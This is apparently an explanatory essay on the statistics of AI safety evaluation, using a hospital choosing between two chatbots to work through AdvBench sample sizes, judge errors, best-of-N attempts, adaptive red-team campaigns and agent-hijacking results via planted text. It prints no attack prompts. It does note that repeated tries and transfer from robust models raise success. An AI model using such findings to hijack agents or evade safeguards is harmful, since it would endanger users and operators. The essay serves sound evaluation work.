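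The hospital can largely avoid the problem by choosing the test messages after both systems have answered them. During the trial, it sends live messages to both systems through the channel it will use after the purchase, while its staff continue to sort the messages themselves. It then draws a random sample for the nurses to mark. The systems cannot tell which messages will be marked, because nobody has chosen them yet. With 148 shared messages in the sample, the original guarantee of 5 points applies to the trial period, and d only has to cover how much the gap might change afterwards.

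## AdvBench: fixed red-team prompts and rare harms

Many safety tests send a system a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced one such list, AdvBench, and described it as 500 harmful instructions. Bandana Kaur, of the research arm of the security company APIsec, gives the number as 520 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

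Suppose the hospital opens a chatbot to the public and expects 100,000 harmful requests a year. It gives all 520 prompts, exactly as written, to both candidate systems and adopts the one with fewer harmful answers. The gap is now the difference between the systems' harm rates, where a system's harm rate is the share of harmful requests it complies with. The calculations start by treating the prompts as independent random draws from the requests the hospital will receive, although this makes AdvBench look more reliable than it is.

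### An epsilon that any choice satisfies

If two systems each comply with less than 1% of harmful requests, their compliance rates differ by less than 1 percentage point. With an epsilon of 1 point, choosing either system is therefore epsilon-optimal by Manski and Tetenov's definition. The hospital could meet its target without running any prompts, even if it chose a system that gives 900 harmful answers a year over one that gives 100.

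Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help at harm rates this low either. With 520 shared prompts, it limits maximum regret to 2.7 percentage points, but a coin toss between two systems with harm rates below 1% has a maximum regret of only half a point.

Epsilon therefore has to be small compared with the harm rates. One option is a tenth of the highest rate the hospital thinks possible. If that highest rate is 1%, epsilon is 0.001, or 100 extra harmful answers a year. Whether 100 is acceptable depends on what the answers contain. A hospital could not tolerate 100 correct explanations of how to poison someone, though the same number of insulting jokes would be a nuisance.

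### From 184,000 prompts to about 600

With an epsilon of 0.001, the Hoeffding formula for two separate arms requires about 184,000 prompts per system. If both systems answer the same prompts, the paired formula requires about 368,000. Knowing that both harm rates are at most 1% doesn't lower these numbers, because the regret bound is largest when the rates differ by about 0.16 percentage points, and two rates below 1% can differ by that much.

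The normal approximation does use this knowledge. For an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With n prompts per system, the standard error of the difference is at most √(0.0198/n). Maximum regret is about 0.17 standard errors, and setting this equal to 0.001 gives n = 572, or roughly 600 prompts per system.

The Hoeffding figure is about 320 times larger. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for a variance as high as 0.25, which is 25 times the variance here, and the remaining factor of 12.7 is the one from the drug trial (25 × 12.7 ≈ 320).

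The figure of 600 is approximate and comes with no guarantee. It relies on the normal curve, which is a doubtful description of a count that averages only about six. As a check, suppose the true rates are 1% and 0.6%. With 600 prompts each, the hospital should expect 6 harmful answers from one system and 3.6 from the other. Adding up the probabilities of the possible counts, with ties broken by a coin toss, gives a 22% chance of adopting the worse system. The regret is about 0.09 percentage points, which is within epsilon. The approximation is slightly cautious because it gives both systems the variance of a 1% rate, and two systems with different rates can't both be at the 1% limit. Allowing for that lowers the requirement to about 450 prompts.

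If both harm rates are at most 1%, the discordance rate is at most 2%. Bernstein's inequality then guarantees the same epsilon with about 7,600 shared prompts. The normal approximation gives about 580, so AdvBench is nearly large enough by that standard.

All the smaller figures depend on the 1% ceiling. If both systems comply with about 20% of harmful requests, testing each on 600 prompts leaves a maximum regret of 0.4 points, four times epsilon. The hospital would notice that the ceiling was wrong, because it would see around 120 harmful answers from each system.

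| Highest plausible harm rate | Epsilon | Hoeffding bound, prompts per system | Normal approximation, prompts per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 1,840 | 52 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 184,000 | 570 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 18.4 million | 5,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 1.84 billion | 58,000 |

Each time the harm rate and epsilon fall tenfold, the Hoeffding bound grows a hundredfold and the approximate sample grows tenfold. In every row, the approximate sample is just large enough for a system at the highest plausible rate to give five or six harmful answers on average.

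Marking errors matter more when harms are rarer. If the true harm rate is 0.1% and an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. Even if the false alarms affect both systems equally, they raise the variance about elevenfold, so the comparison needs about eleven times as many prompts. The hospital can remove the false alarms by having people check every flagged answer, but this won't find harmful answers that the judge missed.

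### Harms that count for more

Some harmful answers are much worse than others. Suppose the hospital counts the worst kind as L times as bad as an ordinary one and keeps epsilon at 0.001 ordinary harmful answers per request. Scores then range from 0 to L, and because the Hoeffding sample size grows with the square of the range, it is L² times as large. If L is 10, the hospital needs 18.4 million prompts per system, and if L is 100, it needs 1.84 billion. Counting the worst harm as 100 times as bad increases the sample size as much as making epsilon 100 times smaller.

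The sample size from the normal approximation grows more slowly if the severe harms are also rarer. For a harm that is 100 times as bad and occurs at most once in 10,000 requests, the variance of the score is about 100 times that of an ordinary harm with a 1% rate, so the approximate sample size rises from 570 to about 58,000. If the severe harm were as common as the ordinary one, the approximate sample size would also grow by a factor of L².

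The theorem doesn't cover harms with no upper limit, and a better inequality can't solve this. Suppose one answer in ten million does ten million times as much damage as an ordinary harmful answer. On average, such answers add as much harm per request as complying with every harmful request. A test of 100,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of producing one. If the damage grows and the answers become proportionally rarer, the average harm stays the same, but the chance of seeing one in the test falls towards zero.

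Kawato and Sakaguchi prove a related result for normally distributed estimates. When the noise has no upper limit, the worst-case regret is half the largest possible gap at every sample size, which is no better than choosing by coin toss. The hospital could cap severity and apply the theorem again, but the guarantee would then not cover any damage above the cap.

### What a clean result proves

Kaur calculates how much a tester should change their mind when a system gives no harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts. The paper defends benchmarks for common harms, and its arithmetic is easy to check, although a security company might benefit if customers decided that benchmarks were not enough.

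Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a system's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A single prompt gets a safe answer with probability 1 − p under the higher rate and 1 − p/2 under the lower one. With n independent prompts and no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

To get the new odds on the higher rate, the tester multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. When p is 1%, each safe answer multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The odds halve after 138 safe answers and fall to a tenth of their starting value after 458. A tester who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a probability of about 9%.

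For small p, the ratio is close to exp(−np/2), so the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a tester could feasibly run. Even if all 100,000 results are clean, they can't halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A tester who could run a million prompts could halve the odds down to a rate ten times lower, but it would be hard to write a million independent prompts.

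The formula agrees with an older rule from medicine. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand considered what doctors can conclude about the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that if none of n patients has the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. Similarly, a system with harm rate p gives n safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

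Kaur's ratio becomes the same expression, (1 − p)ⁿ, if the lower rate is zero instead of p/2. When p is 1%, it falls below 0.05 after 299 prompts. With a lower rate of 0.5%, it takes 595 prompts to fall that far, because 1% is harder to distinguish from 0.5% than from zero. For 520 clean results, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.58%, and Kaur's exact calculation gives 0.57%.

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for a clean result. The middle row shows how many prompts are needed for a system with the stated harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

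| What the clean result achieves | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of a false pass below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

How far the tester needs to shift the odds depends on how bad each mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to shift a hundredfold. At a 1% rate this takes 915 prompts, only twice as many as a tenfold shift. Severity matters much less here than in the Hoeffding bound, where making a mistake 100 times as bad multiplies the sample by 10,000. This is because Kaur considers only two possible harm rates and assigns a probability to each, while the regret guarantee has to hold for every pair of rates, including pairs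 that are very close together.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful answer in 520 prompts. When the higher rate is 0.1%, one harmful answer multiplies the odds on that rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. The harmful answer is the stronger evidence whenever the higher rate is below about 0.13%. When the higher rate is 1%, Kaur finds that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, but both results then favor the lower rate. A system with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so a system that gives only one probably has the lower rate. The paper acknowledges this reversal, although its opening comparison could leave a reader thinking that a clean result had outweighed evidence of danger.

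All these rates depend on how the judge marks answers. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers raises the measured rate, which can make a category of harm feasible to test. The clean result then applies to harmful and borderline answers combined.

### Certifying one system and choosing between two

Choosing between two systems depends on the difference between their harm rates. Kaur notes that a test can be too small to detect that difference even when it is large enough to certify that one system's rate is below some limit. If certification requires 299 clean results, a system with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%, with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, takes about 3,679 prompts per system. AdvBench has 22.6% power for this comparison, and none of the eight safety tests that Kaur examined reaches 80%.

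As on the Open LLM Leaderboard, low power matters less to a buyer who has to adopt one of the systems anyway. If the systems' rates were 1% and 0.5% and each was tested on 520 prompts, the hospital would pick the worse system about 18% of the time, so its expected regret would be about 0.09 percentage points.

Two systems can both pass certification and still be tied. If neither gives a harmful answer on AdvBench, the hospital can say with 95% confidence about either one that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, but it has to choose between them by tossing a coin. Such ties become likely when harms are rare. With true rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, both systems would have a clean result about 46% of the time, and the hospital would adopt the system with twice the harm rate in about 41% of tests.

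Old prompt sets are especially likely to produce such ties. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists results for 81 systems on 995 prompts from human red-team conversations and marks the set as saturated, which means it no longer separates leading systems well. If two systems gave no harmful responses to the 995 prompts, we could put each one's rate of harmful responses below about 0.3%, but we could not tell which was safer.

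Conversely, if one system complies with 20 prompts and the other with 40, the hospital has a clear reason to prefer the first, but the result doesn't show that it is safe. A buyer who can reject both systems needs certification as well as a comparison.

Comparing systems by the upper limit from a test with no failures can lead to a poor choice. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe an established medical procedure with a known complication rate of 0.1% and a new one that has caused no complications in 500 uses. The rule of three gives the new procedure an upper limit of 0.6%, which makes it look six times as dangerous. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events, which gives 0.08% and favours the new procedure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that using upper 95% limits in later decisions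 can backfire.

The empirical success rule also adopts the new system, because its observed harm rate of zero is below 0.1%. If the old system's harm rate is known to be 0.1% and a buyer switches only after 500 clean results from the new one, maximum regret is about 0.045 percentage points. This maximum occurs when the new system's true harm rate is about 0.3%, which gives it a 22% chance of 500 clean results. That regret is small in absolute terms but almost half the old system's harm rate, so a buyer who set epsilon at a tenth of that rate would need a longer test.

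### Prompt families

Many requests in safety tests are variations on a theme, so AdvBench's prompts are not independent draws. Anthropic (2022) mapped the attacks from its own red-teaming exercise and found that they clustered by theme. Attacks related to misinformation succeeded more often than those related to digital piracy.

In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. For AdvBench, that would reduce 520 prompts to about 153 independent ones. At a 1% harm rate, a clean result could then still shift the odds twofold, which takes 138 independent prompts, but keeping false passes below 5% would take 299.

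This correction can give a clean result too little weight. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family's harm rate is drawn from a beta distribution. For a system with an average harm rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.5% if the prompts are independent, about 8% under the beta-binomial model, and 21% if the tester replaces 520 with 153. AdvBench misses the 5% standard under both corrections, but only narrowly under the beta-binomial model, where 25 families of 25 prompts would be enough to meet it.

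For choosing between two systems, the same design effect would raise the approximate requirement from 580 shared prompts to about 2,000, if the differences between the systems are as clustered as one system's scores. Adding prompts to the same families would not be enough. AdvBench would have about 21 families of this size, and at a rho of 0.1 they are equivalent to at most about 210 independent prompts, however many prompts they contain. The hospital would need at least 58 families.

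Apart from the problem of families, AdvBench was never a sample of real requests. Kaur compared its prompts with those of another safety test, HarmBench, and with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave almost the same result. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely AdvBench resembles real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure this.

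When harms are rare, even a slight mismatch between AdvBench and real harmful requests is serious. If the gap between the systems on AdvBench could differ from their gap on real requests by 0.1 percentage points, that difference alone could account for all the regret allowed by an epsilon of 0.001.

### Four harmful results in 328

Published safety results often omit the numbers a buyer would need for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one binary harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model's responses to four of 328 held-out prompts were judged more harmful than a standard refusal.

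If each prompt counts as one observation, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The likelihood ratio also works when some results are harmful. Each harmful result doubles the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate, and each of the 324 safe ones multiplies them by about 0.995. Together they multiply the odds by about 3.1, which is moderate evidence for the higher rate.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the model card does not give the number of harmful ones. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. A hospital would want to know this share because each of its users receives one response, not five.

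The model card also says that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. Responses to the same prompt were therefore correlated, so the responses cannot count as 1,640 independent observations. Kaur points out that Anthropic could easily have resolved the ambiguity by stating what it counted as one observation and reporting either the intraclass correlation or the effective sample size.

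## Red teams that adapt to each system

AdvBench gives every system the same prompts, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured how much adapting the attack matters for agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack succeeded if text planted in an agent's data made the agent carry out the attacker's task. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest one that red-teamers developed for this model worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

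Suppose the hospital hires a red-teamer to attack its two candidate chatbots. The red-teamer chooses each attempt after reading the last reply, so the attempts depend on one another. Because the two chatbots reply differently, they soon receive different attempts, and the hospital can no longer subtract one score from the other item by item.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two attack success rates can be compared. It starts from a threat model that specifies the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under (such as their access to the system and their resources), and the criterion for success. Together these define the estimand, which is the probability of success that the measured rate estimates.

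Two rates are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence. Their counterexample is a trial that reports two-year survival on a new treatment and three-year survival on the old one. The new treatment could look better merely because its patients had less time to die, and recruiting more patients wouldn't correct this. For the second condition, the prompts have to represent the attackers' goals and the judge has to apply the stated criterion.

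The prompts can fail this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI providers' usage policies. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts on political activities. Seven others were borderline and two were harmless. A hospital that picked the system with the lower attack success rate on such prompts might get the one that refuses more harmless questions.

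Their argument applies to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. A red team that only looks for examples of bad behaviour for the developer to fix doesn't need this kind of threat model.

### One try or the best of many

Studies that report attack success rates often allow different numbers of tries. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method picked the most promising of 392 replies to each prompt, while the older one got a single reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

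To separate the two effects, they put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model, and collected 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 settings. When they counted one reply per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting and rose only at the highest temperatures. The rate climbed as the temperature increased when they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 replies was harmful.

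The difference between the success rates for one try and for 49 depends on how the successes are spread over the prompts. If 20 prompts always worked and the other 80 never did, both rates would be 20%. If all 100 prompts worked 20% of the time, almost every one would succeed at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature gave more prompts a small chance of success, which moved the model from the first pattern towards the second.

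Allowing attackers repeated tries can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A always complies with one harmful request in five and never with the rest, while system B complies with any harmful request 5% of the time. With one try per request, attackers succeed on 20% of requests to A and 5% of requests to B. With 49 tries, they still succeed on 20% for A, but on 92% for B. The hospital therefore has to decide how persistent it expects attackers to be before it can say which chatbot is safer.

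CAISI found a smaller effect on five hijacking tasks, where the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If each try had succeeded 57% of the time on every task, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

A buyer who can't run many tries per request can estimate what more tries would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution. The share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tries. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. Their tries are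 independent repetitions, though, so a tester who learns from each reply could succeed in fewer tries.

### Judges that err differently on the two systems

Even with the same number of tries, a judge can make equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

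In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, α is 50% for both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system.

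They also cite a case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. With a rule-based judge, attacks succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Feng and colleagues' results at 1,000 tries show a smaller reversal. Under one judge, an automated attacker succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% to Llama-3.1-8B, so GPT-4.1-mini looked safer. Under the other, the rates were 88.6% and 88.0%. A different attacker made Llama look safer under both judges.

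As with the single judge in MT-Bench, more attempts don't remove this bias. An adaptive tester who sees the judge's verdicts can make it worse by steering towards replies that the judge wrongly flags.

### What the mathematics still gives

Hoeffding's bound can still hold when attempts depend on one another. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) recounts that Hoeffding proved the inequality for independent observations and then discussed dependent ones, and that Kazuoki Azuma later extended it to martingales. A martingale is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, given everything that has happened so far.

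Suppose each red-team attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus its chance of success given all the earlier attempts and replies. The running total of these differences is a martingale. Hoeffding's original proof needed independence to bound each observation's factor separately. For a martingale, the proof bounds the factors one at a time, starting with the last attempt. Given everything before that attempt, its factor is still at most exp(c²/8), so the proof can replace the factor with that bound, then do the same for the attempt before it, and so on back to the first.

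For n attempts, write X̄ for the measured success rate and p̄ for the average of those chances. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

P(X̄ − p̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

which is exactly the bound for independent items. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) states a version for steps of any bounded size. With 2,000 attempts, the measured rate is within about 3 points of p̄ in at least 95% of tests.

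But p̄ is only the average chance of success along the path this tester happened to take. Another tester would have tried other things and had a different p̄. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) state in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the quantity their bounds estimate may change with every observation and may even be random. Their intervals are time-uniform, so they remain valid whenever the tester stops. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) makes essentially no assumption about how the average changes. These methods solve the problems of dependence and early stopping, but they still estimate only the average for the path this tester took.

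### How one tester can favour the worse system

Suppose each chatbot has one serious weakness. Until the tester finds it, 1% of attempts succeed. Afterwards, 20% succeed on A and 60% on B. The tester makes 2,000 attempts on each system and is equally likely to find a weakness after 200 attempts or after 1,800, independently for A and B. The path averages are then:

| When the tester finds the weakness | System A | System B |
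|---|---|---|
| After 200 attempts | 18.1% | 54.1% |
| After 1,800 attempts | 2.9% | 6.9% |

Averaged over many testers, attacks succeed 10.5% of the time on A and 30.5% on B, so A is safer by 20 points. But one tester in four finds A's weakness early and B's late. Such a tester measures about 18% on A and 7% on B, and the hospital adopts B. The 11-point difference is much larger than the 3-point margins from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, so the evidence looks conclusive. With a single tester, the hospital's expected regret is a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points.

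In this example, about 560 more attempts on each system would correct the ranking, because B's weakness would have had time to show in the results. The hospital can't know this, because it doesn't know whether there is another weakness to find. It was misled by how long the tester took to find two weaknesses. Those two times were chance outcomes, and the ranking depended on them however many thousands of attempts the tester made.

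The hospital might try to restore shared items by recording the attacks on one system and replaying them on the other, but this favors the system that the tester did not attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition on all 13 of the competition's models. The results depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally broken. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

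### Making the campaign the observation

The fix is to count testers instead of attempts. Kaur calls one tester's whole sequence of attempts on a system a campaign. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and must carry nothing over from the first.

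Each campaign needs an outcome between 0 and 1, which the hospital defines before testing starts. It could be the share of listed goals that the tester achieves in a day, or 1 if the tester gets any seriously harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Within a campaign, the tester can adapt freely.

Suppose the hospital draws R testers at random from a stated population, and each of them attacks both systems. Each tester then counts as one observation, as each template did in GSM-Symbolic, and maximum regret is at most 0.61/√R.

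With 20 testers, the bound is about 14 percentage points, and lowering it to 5 points takes 148 testers. The normal approximation gives only about 4 points for 20 testers. In the example with the two weaknesses, a hospital using 20 testers would choose the worse system less than once in a thousand tests.

A campaign can reveal much more than a prompt, so fewer observations don't necessarily mean less information. Kaur imagines a campaign that breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds as far between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also breaks acceptable systems 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns lower the odds less than that single one. A tester who breaks both of the hospital's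 candidates, or neither, also contributes a difference of zero when the outcome is recorded only as success or failure.

### Equal effort and a stated population

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed lacked these controls. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could switch freely between models, so these two received different numbers of attempts, about 12,000 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers did hide the models' names and shuffle their order for each participant, which stopped people from choosing a target by reputation.

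A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. One participant supplied 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. The attack success rate counts these as 63 successes, although they came from one discovery. For agents that use software tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts.

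The broad ranking is probably still right. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. In the replay, Claude Opus 4.5 was also the most robust model, with 2.5% of the attacks working, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3 VL 235B did worse than Gemini, at 53%, so the order among the weaker models is less certain.

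A hospital can avoid much of this doubt by giving every tester the same number of hours on each system and randomising which one comes first. It should also say whom the testers represent, because the guarantee covers only that group. If twenty people are drawn from a security firm's staff, the guarantee is about that firm's staff. If the testers are twenty runs of one automated attacker with different seeds, it is about that attacker alone, just as a single judge's marks describe only that judge's preferences.

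Any real attackers who are unlike all the testers belong to the unsampled share kappa, which counts against epsilon before testing begins. Even when testers are drawn from the right population, a sample can miss rare skills. If one in 50 testers could break a system, a sample of 20 would include no such tester about two thirds of the time.

### Lessons carried from one system to the other

A tester who has spent a day on A starts on B with new ideas. Participants in the competition could also take what had worked on one model and reuse it on another. Randomising the order spreads this advantage over both systems, but the effects cancel only if lessons from A help on B as much as lessons from B help on A.

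Practice on one system may not help testers equally on the other. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed on more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Suppose fresh testers succeed 30% of the time on A and 50% on B, and practice on A raises their success rate on B by 20 percentage points, while practice on B doesn't help on A. If half the testers start on each system, the measured rates are 30% and 60%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, but the hospital still correctly chooses A. If the lessons carried only from B to A, they would have to add more than 40 points to reverse the ranking. If every tester also started on B, 20 points would produce a tie and anything more would reverse the ranking.

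The hospital can remove the problem by using only each tester's first campaign. With 20 testers, ten start on A and ten on B, and the two-arm bound is again 0.43/√10 ≈ 0.14. The second campaigns don't improve the Hoeffding guarantee, and the hospital could save money by skipping them. They are useful in practice because comparing each tester's two campaigns cancels differences in skill, which may be large. Testers must also not share discoveries during the test. If they work in teams, each team counts as one observation.

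### Attackers who improve after deployment

The guarantee covers attackers like the testers, with the same time and knowledge. After the hospital opens its chatbot, attackers can spend months on it and publish what works. In the competition, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of them. Some conditions favoured the participants, who could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues don't treat the success rates as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

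Once a successful attack is published, the share of attackers who could have found one also matters less. Suppose 1% of attackers can break A and 0.5% can break B. A test that averages over attackers favours B. But if 1,000 people attack each chatbot, at least one will almost certainly succeed on either, and everyone else can copy the method. The hospital would then care more about how much damage a known attack does and how quickly the developer can block it. Twenty testers are too few to rule out success rates this low. Even if all 20 fail to break a system, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of similar testers would succeed.

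Any later change in the gap between the systems adds to the mismatch d, which more testers cannot reduce. Attackers may find a new weakness in one system, or its developer may fix an old one. Repeating the test with new testers after deployment can show whether the ranking has changed, which is useful if the hospital can still switch.
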